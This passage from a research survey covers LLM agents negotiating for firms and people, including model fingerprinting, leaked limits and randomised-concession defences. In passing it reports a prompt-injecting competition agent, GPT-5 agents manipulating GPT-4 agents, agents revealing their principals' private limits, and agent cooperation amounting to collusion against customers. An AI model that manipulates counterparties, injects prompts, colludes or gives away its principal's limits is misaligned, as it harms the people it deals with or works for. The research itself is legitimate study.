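Urgency alone had no such consistent effect. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. In the second version, confirmed urgency almost eliminated agreements. An agent that knows its counterparty is desperate can evidently demand too much and lose the sale.

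Huang and colleagues describe the budget result as exploitation, but they ran only three negotiations per setting. The 56% share is also unremarkable, since GPT-5.5 sellers averaged the same share in the household-goods experiment without knowing the buyer's limit. The purchaser's instructions also described its tight deadline, which may have weakened its bargaining regardless of what the supplier knew.

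Other models have not responded to this kind of pressure. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models bargained with copies of themselves over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers varied each side's deadline and its alternatives to a deal. When the agents also had background on the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. People who had earlier negotiated over the same house, without the added pressure, settled at about $230,000.

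### Why the results conflict

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, a 2024 workshop paper by Deng and colleagues that Cosentino and colleagues cite, lightly prompted models did exploit asymmetric information when price was the only term. The number of terms could explain why the car sellers failed to do the same, but not the household-goods result, since those agents also bargained only over price.

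Opening offers may be a better explanation. In the household-goods experiment, the uninformed agent had a range and opened near its extreme. In the supplier experiment, the informed agent knew the purchaser's budget, so it could make an extreme opening offer just below it. In the car sale, the first price largely determined the final one, and a list of priorities doesn't contain a price. If this explanation is right, information helps a current model when it leads to a bolder opening offer and hurts when it leads to a more reasonable one. A direct test would give uninformed agents ranges of different widths, or no range.

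None of the three experiments from spring 2026 let the informed side make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, the case where theory predicts the largest gain. In the household-goods experiment, the agents moved simultaneously. In the supplier-purchaser experiment, the purchaser could answer each offer with its own price. In the car sale, each side's walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so neither had much reason to refuse a deal. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how models behave than about whether the theory is wrong.

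The Qwen3-8B buyer shows that training for profit also matters, though newer models may need less of it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in self-play, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Buyers and sellers took turns, and the last message could only accept or reject, so in the shortest version one side made a single final offer.

In the six-message version, the researchers compared agents that knew only whether a deal was possible with agents that knew both exact limits. They scored an even split as 1, a 90–10 split as 0.36 and no deal as 0. Exact limits lowered Grok 4.7's average score from 0.71 to 0.17 but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. In a separate test where agents traded several goods, exact values led GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to make more counteroffers that increased their own gain while reducing the total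 gain. Both sides had the same information in these tests, so the comparisons don't measure the advantage of knowing more than the other side. They suggest that some newer models bargain harder when they have exact figures.

A principal therefore shouldn't reveal its limit in the hope that the other agent will fail to use it. Each of the Qwen3-8B training runs took at most 192 hours on a single graphics processor, or one day on eight, which many firms could afford.

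A firm may not need to train its agent. It could instead withhold the counterparty's limit from the agent and tell it, for example, to open at $2.50 and refuse anything below $2.30. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) offers some support for this. It covers 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The models' developers were a better predictor of who gained than the models' general ability. But the division of the surplus depended most on how patient the agents' instructions told them to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation.

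## How the choice of model divides the gains

The model behind an agent affects the price, and the counterparty usually can't see which model it is. Principals may not even know whether their own agent's model is weak. Liang and Xu measured the effect on price in a supply-contract experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (current version July 2026).

In the experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, taking turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and earn nothing without a deal. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller thinks the two equally likely. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which costs $2,400 to make and brings in about $4,560 on average, since some units may go unsold. The surplus is therefore about $2,160, and ten percentage points of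 it are worth about $216 per contract.

Liang and Xu used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In self-play, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The share was between 38% and 42% for each OpenAI model and between 44% and 54% for each Google model, but it ranged from 53% for Qwen2.5-14B to 91% for Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max.

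The buyer's share of 91% in self-play could mean that Qwen3-Max is a very tough buyer or a very soft seller. Only matches against other models can show which. The researchers paired the three flagships in both roles, with 240 negotiations for each combination. Every negotiation ended in a deal.

| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
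| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

*Buyer's average share of the surplus.*

Qwen3-Max got the largest share of the gains as a buyer whichever model was selling, and the smallest as a seller whichever model was buying. When it sold to the other two developers' flagships, it kept only 27% on average. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model in mixed pairings, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer. But half of Gemini's purchases in those pairings were from Qwen, the weakest seller, whereas Qwen had to buy from the two stronger sellers.

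Swapping which model bought and which sold changed the buyer's share of the surplus by 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and 18 points for Gemini and Qwen. With an 18-point difference, Gemini would keep about 59% of the surplus against Qwen if it bought and sold equally often.

These swings understate how much a firm's choice of model matters, because a firm normally knows whether it is buying or selling. When the buyer's agent runs on Gemini 3 Pro, a seller using GPT-5.2 or Gemini keeps about 46% of the surplus, while one using Qwen3-Max keeps only 21%. On the high-demand contract, the difference is more than $500.

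Qwen3-Max's deals in self-play achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus, so it isn't generally incompetent. As a seller, though, it tended to respond passively with its cost plus a margin, while Gemini's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. Having Qwen as the seller also reduced the total surplus. Its sales to GPT-5.2 achieved 92% of what was possible, compared with over 98% when GPT-5.2 sold to Qwen.

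Persuasive language can't account for the differences between developers. When Liang and Xu repeated the self-play negotiations with numbers only, the Qwen models still favoured buyers most. Language did affect the split for some models. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% without messages.

### Loss-making contracts and the patience setting

The weakest models sometimes agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to reject them. Liang and Xu divided each developer's models into three tiers. The rate of loss-making contracts was 19.2% in the lowest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier and zero among the flagships.

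Even within the lowest tier, the rate varied from 36% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B to 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three that can reason before it answers. The other two are also older, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

Most of these contracts hurt the buyer, whose profit is harder to calculate. Suppose demand averages 40 units and the buyer orders 40. It will sell about 36 on average, for $2,160. An agent that expects to sell all 40 counts on $2,400, so it might agree to pay $2,300 and lose an average of $140. A firm can prevent this with a simple program that checks the expected profit before the agent accepts.

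The instructions also gave each side a discount factor, which is how much a dollar received one round later is worth now, and both agents knew both numbers. In self-play, the buyer got 71% of the surplus when its factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the factors were swapped. Equilibrium theory predicts a much wider gap, with the buyer getting about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second.

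Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation to patience, but their calculation explained only 15% of the total variation. It compared patience with the model's tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer, but left out the developer. In self-play, the buyer's share differed by more than 50 points between OpenAI's and Alibaba's flagships, compared with 31 points between those two patience settings.

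Still, changing a number in the instructions is easier than changing the model, and the best number isn't always the true one. When the seller's real discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions said 0.9. When it really was 0.9, the true number worked best for all nine. There was no such simple pattern for buyers. Even when delay reduced their payoff only slightly, five of the nine models did better with instructions that understated their patience.

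In these tests, the counterparty also saw the number and could respond to it. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when a principal's patience stays private, as it usually would between firms.

### The Yale tournament

In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading AI models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported the announcement and noted that it didn't name the models. The numbers match those of the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, published in April, so this is probably the same work.

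The five models in that tournament date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. Neither side knew the other's price limit, and for 200 of the listings no price could satisfy both limits. The seller always named a price first, which may help explain why sellers did better than buyers overall.

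| Model | Developer | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 24.3% | 57.6% |

*Average share of the surplus in completed deals, over all five counterparties.*

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller and closed 96% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, giving up about two-thirds of the room it had left in each round. It didn't get better prices by doing so, and it closed only 86% of possible deals, the lowest rate of any buyer.

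When no price could suit both sides, o3 sometimes got the other agent to accept a loss. GPT-4.1 sellers facing an o3 buyer sold below their own limit in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers did so in 9.5%. This never happened when o3 sold to another copy of itself.

The tournament also suggests that knowing which developer made a counterparty's agent reveals little about how hard it will bargain. OpenAI's o3 kept 13 points more than its GPT-4.1 as a buyer and 19 points more as a seller. Google's two models were 21 points apart as buyers.

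### A disadvantage that people did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real possessions, so its participants, unlike simulated buyers and sellers, could say whether they felt cheated. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Claude agents then traded on their behalf in the company's Slack without asking them to approve the deals.

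Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are meaningful given an average price of only about $20. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

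After the trading, participants rated the results of all four markets without knowing which one was real. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals didn't differ significantly either.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred what Opus got them, and 11 what Haiku got them. Tossing a coin for each person would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

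These people could compare four versions of their results. In an ordinary market, the bike's owner would see only one sale, at $38, which looks like a reasonable price for a broken bike. Complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal that an agent is weak. To find out, a firm has to run the same negotiations with another model, as Anthropic did.

Both models came from one developer, so Project Deal doesn't show how agents from different developers would fare against each other. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and at least one asked for a friendly agent to avoid looking like a haggler to coworkers. With only a few dollars at stake on most items, they may also have cared more about what they got than about the price. A firm that loses 12% on every purchase would have more reason to check the price.

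An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, published in 2025, found a smaller price difference. Buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than buyers whose agent was equally capable, according to *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. But 2% of the price can be a large part of the gain. On a $33,000 car, it is $660, about a third of the $2,000 that the buyer in the earlier example stood to gain.

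Zhu and colleagues also found deals similar to the loss-making contracts. One buyer hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

### Whether better instructions can make up for a weaker model

In Project Deal, as in Project Swap, the choice of model mattered more than asking for an aggressive agent, which had no clear effect. Sellers who asked for one got about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to ask for higher prices, and Anthropic found no significant difference after accounting for that. Buyers who asked for one didn't pay less.

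Instructions appear to have mattered more in the competition that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran for *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Participants wrote and refined instructions for their agents, including the prompt-injecting Inject+Voss, and the agents then bargained with one another. Walsh reports in an article for MIT Sloan that warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms, but more of their negotiations ended without a deal.

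The two results may differ because the competitors worked to make their instructions effective, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in a short chat. An instruction to negotiate hard is also less specific than a discount factor or an opening price, so the agent has to decide what it means.

The success of warm agents is consistent with o3's success with extreme opening prices, since an agent can be friendly in its messages and still ask for three times its limit. The results of the tournament and the competition seem to conflict on whether toughness leads to fewer deals, but o3 made large concessions after its opening price, which an agent with aggressive instructions might not do.

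### Skill, habit or knowledge of the counterparty

A model might get better deals because it is more skilled, meaning it calculates correctly, refuses bad offers and adapts to the situation. It might instead have a fixed habit, such as opening high, that happens to work against the models it meets. Or it might exploit information about how its counterparty tends to bargain.

Switching roles helps separate skill from habit. A more skilled model should do better as both buyer and seller, as Opus did against Haiku and o3 did in the Yale tournament. GPT-5.2 also beat the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles, keeping 52% of the surplus as the buyer and 65% as the seller. Some evidence suggests that the best models are also skilled by human standards. *PieArena* (2026) had models negotiate business-school cases against one another and concluded that the strongest perform at the level of MBA students.

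Qwen3-Max's results look more like habit, since it favours the buyer whichever side it is on. Qwen 2.5, an older model, may have had a milder form of the same habit. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, it trailed most of the other models but did better as a buyer, according to the blog Fanatical Futurist (2025). GPT-3.5, by contrast, did worst in both roles, as one would expect of a less skilled model.

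It is harder to tell whether high opening offers reflect skill or habit. The small OpenAI models that Shah and colleagues tested kept settling at the same extreme prices whether their position was strong or weak, which suggests habit. o3 might have opened high because it had worked out that this would get it a better deal, or because it always opens high. Pairing it with an agent that walks away from extreme offers would help distinguish these explanations. A skilled bargainer that can see how earlier negotiations ended should learn to open lower against such an agent.

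There is little sign that models exploited the habits of particular counterparties. If they had, some buyers should have gained much more than others from facing a soft seller. In the contract experiment, replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max, a softer seller, raised all three buyers' shares by similar amounts (28.5 points for GPT-5.2, 24.7 for Gemini and 32.3 for Qwen).

The Yale results are similar. As a seller, o3 kept 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% against another copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a form of screening, with o3 adjusting its price to each buyer. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's share as a buyer, averaged over all five sellers, was 23 points lower than o3's, so a gap of about 21 points with o3 as the seller is no more than one would expect.

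One comparison does suggest that the stronger model exploited the weaker one. A GPT-5.2 buyer gained 14 points when the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the seller, while a GPT-5-mini buyer gained only 7. The stronger buyer may have been better at spotting the weaker seller's concessions during the negotiation, which it could do without knowing in advance which model it faced.

If each model is consistently tough or soft in a given role, whichever model it faces, a principal can choose its own model without knowing the counterparty's. Among the three flagships, Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller, and GPT-5.2 was the best seller, or within half a point of the best, against every buyer. Knowing the counterparty's model could still help the principal judge what price to expect and how long to hold out.

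Neither experiment gave the agents much chance to use knowledge of the counterparty's model. Liang and Xu told them about costs, likely demand and patience. Bergemann and colleagues gave them a role, a price limit, a description of the item and general bargaining advice. Neither paper lists the counterparty's model among the facts given to the agents. A direct test would run the same pairing with and without giving the agents the name of the counterparty's model and a record of how it usually bargains. Giving some agents the wrong name would then show whether they were relying on the name or on the offers they received.

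## How agents identify a counterparty and infer its limits

An agent can often identify a counterparty's model even if nobody names it. The older way is to ask questions. LLMmap (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sends eight questions to an application and compares the answers with those of known models. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But an agent that only browses a shop never answers questions, and a negotiating agent may refuse to answer odd ones.

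### Identifying a model from what it does

In May 2026, Lugoloobi and colleagues showed that a website can identify models without asking them anything. They had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A small program in each page recorded clicks, scrolls and key presses, and the time between them. The researchers trained a classifier on sessions whose model they knew and tested it on new sessions.

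The classifier's average F1 score was 0.75 for complete sessions, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. F1 combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest to identify, at 0.96 on one of the Wikipedia tasks, and GLM-4.6V-Flash was the hardest, at 0.45 on one of the shopping tasks.

This takes a fair amount of observation. The average score was only 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A shop would therefore learn little about an agent that goes straight to a product and buys it.

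The agent can't directly notice any of this, because the tracker doesn't change what the page shows and the agents in the main experiment saw only screenshots. An agent that also read the page's code might find the tracker, but websites commonly record clicks for other reasons.

Models differed most in how long they paused and how much the pauses varied. Adding random delays made the original classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, as it relied more on where agents clicked and which keys they pressed. In a separate shopping test, telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure cut the classifier's score from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining raised it to 0.96.

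A classifier trained on sessions from one harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks, did little better than chance on sessions from another. Training on both restored the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore have to collect sessions for each common combination of model and harness, though retraining takes only seconds. New models are a bigger problem, because the classifier was usually only moderately better than chance at detecting that a session came from a model it had never seen. The researchers also assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent, and they didn't vary server location, which could affect timing.

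An agent's writing can also help identify its model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that attack computer systems, using decoy services that required a written record before releasing something the agent wanted. From these records and the agents' statements about themselves, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When they told agents to give a false model name, those statements became useless, but the wording of the agents' text still helped identify the model. A supplier could collect similar text by asking a buyer's agent to justify its offer, although the paper didn't test this.

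### What agents give away in conversation

A seller would usually rather know a buyer agent's mandate than which model it runs on, and agents often reveal parts of their mandate. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) simulated 200 negotiations in which three to seven agents had to agree on a plan, such as how to connect a wind or solar project to the grid. Each agent had private facts that affected what it wanted. In one condition, the instructions also listed which facts to keep secret and the penalties for disclosing them. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and judged whether a reader could infer each secret.

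| Model | Leaked, no secrecy instruction | Leaked, told to keep secrets | Fully disclosed, told to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

*Share of private facts leaked when every agent in a negotiation ran on the same model.*

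Most leaks were hints. For example, an official with a hidden financial stake in a project might mention that its success would be good for their career. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4 tended to leak much of their information by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick took longer.

Secrecy was difficult in these scenarios because the private facts were part of the problem the agents had to solve. A price limit is easier to keep private, since an agent can name a price without saying how far it would go, but many agents still reveal it. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. They stated the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

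In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent, running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but threatened a formal complaint if it didn't get at least $145, which was the customer's limit. They settled at $145. Gemma-4-26B-A4B was among the most discreet of the 17 models. Probing for private information raised disclosure of the limit by only about one percentage point on average, so agents that revealed it mostly did so unprompted.

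Liu also measured how much of the available gain an agent loses by stating its limit. A carefully written rule-based agent captured 70% of the gain on average, but none of it with one added sentence stating its limit. Two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, lost about 30 percentage points of the gain when Liu added the sentence to their first message. This comparison includes only negotiations that reached a deal both with and without the sentence.

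These figures are worst cases, because the counterparty was a script that offered exactly the disclosed limit and never changed its offer. Current models often fail to use a limit they know, as the household-goods experiment showed. A simple program that checks each outgoing message for the limit could block such disclosures.

### What concessions reveal

An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. Suppose the car buyer's agent, whose limit is $35,000, offers $27,000, then $31,000, then $33,000. The first increase is $4,000 and the second is half that. If each later increase is also half the previous one, the remaining increases of $1,000, $500, $250 and so on will add up to $2,000, bringing the offers toward $35,000. The dealership's agent can work this out while the offer is still $33,000.

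If a buyer's last increase in its offer was *d* and each increase is *r* times the one before, the remaining increases add up to *dr*/(1 − *r*). *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an insurance buyer with a limit of $3,000 who offers $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950. Here *d* is $100 and *r* is 0.4, so the remaining increases add up to about $67 and the estimated limit is about $3,017.

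The seller needs three offers because it has to estimate *r*. If it has identified the buyer's model, it may already have a good idea of *r*, in which case two offers are enough. In the Yale tournament, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash buyers closed about two-thirds of the gap between their offer and their limit in each round. If such a buyer raises its offer from $26,000 to $32,000, the $6,000 increase suggests that the gap was $9,000, which again puts the limit at $35,000.

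A real negotiation will rarely be this regular. The buyer's agent may slow its concessions because the seller has slowed its own. The formula also finds only the price that the offers are approaching, and a careful principal can set that price lower than the most it would pay.

### Randomised concessions

A buyer can also hide its limit by making its offers less regular. Rani tested this defence in July 2026 on 3,000 simulated negotiations, using rule-based programs instead of language models. The limits ranged from $2,000 to $8,000. Without the defence, each program raised its offers by a fixed formula and reached its limit in the last round. Three machine-learning methods, trained on other negotiations, estimated the limit to within 5% of the range (about $300) 82% to 83% of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed about 10% of the time.

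The defence adds a random amount to each offer, and these amounts shrink as the negotiation nears its end. A final check keeps the offer from exceeding the buyer's limit.

The goal is differential privacy, a standard that statisticians developed to protect people's records in databases. Take two limits that are close together, *θ* and *θ′*, and any set *S* of possible offer sequences. The standard requires that

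Pr(offers in *S*, given *θ*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(offers in *S*, given *θ′*) + *δ*.

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean stronger protection. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, any sequence of offers is at most about 10.5% more likely under one limit than under the other, so the offers barely help an observer tell the two limits apart.

Rani's proof assumes that the final check uses a public ceiling at or above the private limit. It doesn't cover the version used in the simulations, where the programs checked against the private limit itself. In that version, a buyer whose offers keep stopping at exactly $3,000 would reveal its limit.

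The guarantee can also be very weak because *ε* may be large, as Rani acknowledges. By the paper's formula, the tested settings give an *ε* of at least 28 over three rounds, which would allow a sequence of offers to be more than a trillion times as likely under one limit as under the other. The evidence that the defence works therefore comes from the simulations rather than the proof.

In the simulations, accuracy fell by 43 to 50 percentage points, from 81.7% to 38.5% for one method and from 83.0% to 32.5% for another. The methods were still three to four times as accurate as guessing the middle.

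The defence also reduced the share of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take 1.43 times as long. Rani measures the value of a deal as the final price divided by the agent's limit, and reports the rise from 89.0% to 90.8% as a slight improvement. For a buyer, however, that rise means paying more, about $54 on a limit of $3,000.

An observer that adapted to the randomised offers did only 1.6 points better than one that hadn't. In the browser experiment, by contrast, retraining undid most of the effect of random delays. The results probably differ because delays disguise only an agent's timing, not its clicks, whereas Rani's defence randomises the offers that carry the information.

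But Rani's observers only watched, while a real counterparty could choose offers to test how the buyer responds. It could also average out the randomness over many negotiations with a buyer whose limit stays the same.

### Whether knowing the opponent helps

Models behave differently when they believe they know who the other player is, but the direction of the change is hard to predict. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B, in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it earns the most by keeping everything, but both players earn more if both contribute everything than if neither contributes.

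The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less on average if they thought they were playing themselves. When both had instructions to maximise their own points, that belief led all four to contribute 2.0 to 3.3 points more. The largest change under any combination of instructions was about 4 points out of 10.

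Most of these effects shrank to less than a point, and some reversed, when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models who they were playing and no longer asked for their reasoning. When four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with collective instructions, they contributed up to 2.5 points more if told they were playing themselves. No model was given a rival's true name in any of the games.

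A model's name could also be a clue to how it behaves. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) matched small models from three developers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. After cooperating when its opponent did not, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again in the next round 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o mini and 9.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

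These habits affect which strategy scores best. If an opponent never cooperated and the models kept responding at the rates Payne and Alloui-Cros measured, the opponent would average about 3.1 points per round in the long run against Claude 3 Haiku, 1.9 against GPT-4o mini and 1.6 against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Steady cooperation earns 3. Refusing to cooperate would therefore gain almost nothing against Haiku, and an opponent that did so against Gemini, mistaking it for Haiku, would score nearly half less than it would by cooperating.

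A model's behavior in one setting can also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 92.5% of rounds in that tournament, where each round had a 10% chance of being the last. In another tournament, with different opponents and a 75% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated only 2.2% of the time. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7% of the time in both.

An agent may not need to identify its opponent if it can learn the opponent's habits during play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people at rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 scripted programs with exploitable patterns. Against the programs that followed fixed rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 approached their best win rates sooner than people did, though people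 eventually reached similar rates. None of the three models could exploit the most complex fixed-rule program, and the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

A car sale may involve ten offers rather than 300 rounds, so an agent has less evidence of any pattern. A supplier's agent that meets the same buyer every week would have more evidence, but the buyer's agent could change its behaviour in response, which a program with fixed rules can't do.

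*MAGPIE* includes one test in which GPT-5 and GPT-4 agents negotiated together. Juneja and colleagues found manipulation by GPT-5 agents in 50% of cases, compared with 17% to 18% when every agent ran on GPT-5. The GPT-5 agents may have manipulated more because the GPT-4 agents were more compliant, but the 50% figure comes from a manual reading of the transcripts, so the two results may not be comparable. The test also didn't measure whether manipulation got GPT-5 better terms.

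None of the studies cited here tested whether identifying a rival's model raises an agent's profit in cross-play. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that a hostile website that identifies an agent's model could block it, choose attacks that work on it or serve pages that make it spend more on computing, but they measured only how well a site can identify the model. Rani inferred the limits of programs that concede by a formula, and language models may concede less predictably.

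Knowing only the name of a counterparty's model may help an agent little, since the models that bargained hardest in the supply-contract experiment did so against every rival. The name would be more useful to an agent that also had records of how that model concedes.

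## When one agent can read another's program

An agent with a copy of its counterparty's program can run it to see what it does, which is better evidence than any record of past negotiations. Published weights make this partly possible, because they are only one part of an agent. Game theorists usually start from the extreme case of a completely visible program. The outcome depends heavily on whether both agents can read each other's programs or only one can.

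### When both programs are visible

Suppose two players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each choose between collecting $1 and having $3 paid to the other. Collecting leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does, so both collect and end up with $1 each instead of $3.

Suppose each player instead submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates (here, pays the other player) if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects (collects the $1). If both players submit this program, both get $3. A player who switches to a different program gets at most $1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

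*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a more general theorem of Tennenholtz's. Programs can sustain any result that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. If both limits in the car sale are known, that includes every price from $31,000 to $35,000, so letting the agents read each other's programs doesn't determine how they split the surplus.

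If agents cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, one extra space in a program would break the cooperation, as Oesterheld told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026) in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Developers who write their agents separately are unlikely to produce identical text.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that bases its move on the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, and then every earlier program in the chain copies that move. If the probability is 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. A program that always defects against this opponent gets $4 5% of the time and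 $1 the rest of the time, or $1.15 on average, so it would do much better to cooperate and get $3.

Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate only if they can find a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that such a program will cooperate with one that simulates its opponent, and vice versa, so developers don't need to agree on a method. But Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, whereas simulating it only requires running it. Simulation is harder with three or more players, because each program has to simulate several others and the simulations multiply. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which the programs use to determine when to stop.

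Cooperation between agents can also harm other people. Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat mutual cooperation as a model of collusion for this kind of reason, although they are concerned with AI agents that should be checking one another.

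### When only one side can read the other

If one agent runs on an open-weight model and the other on a closed one, the agent on the closed model may be able to read the other's program while revealing little of its own. The game of matching pennies shows how much this can hurt the readable agent. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins $1 from the second if the coins match and pays $1 if they don't. If the second player's program is deterministic and the first player can read it, the first player wins every round. If the program picks heads or tails with equal probability, reading it gives no advantage, and both players average zero. A program that shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 20 cents a round to a reader that always shows heads.

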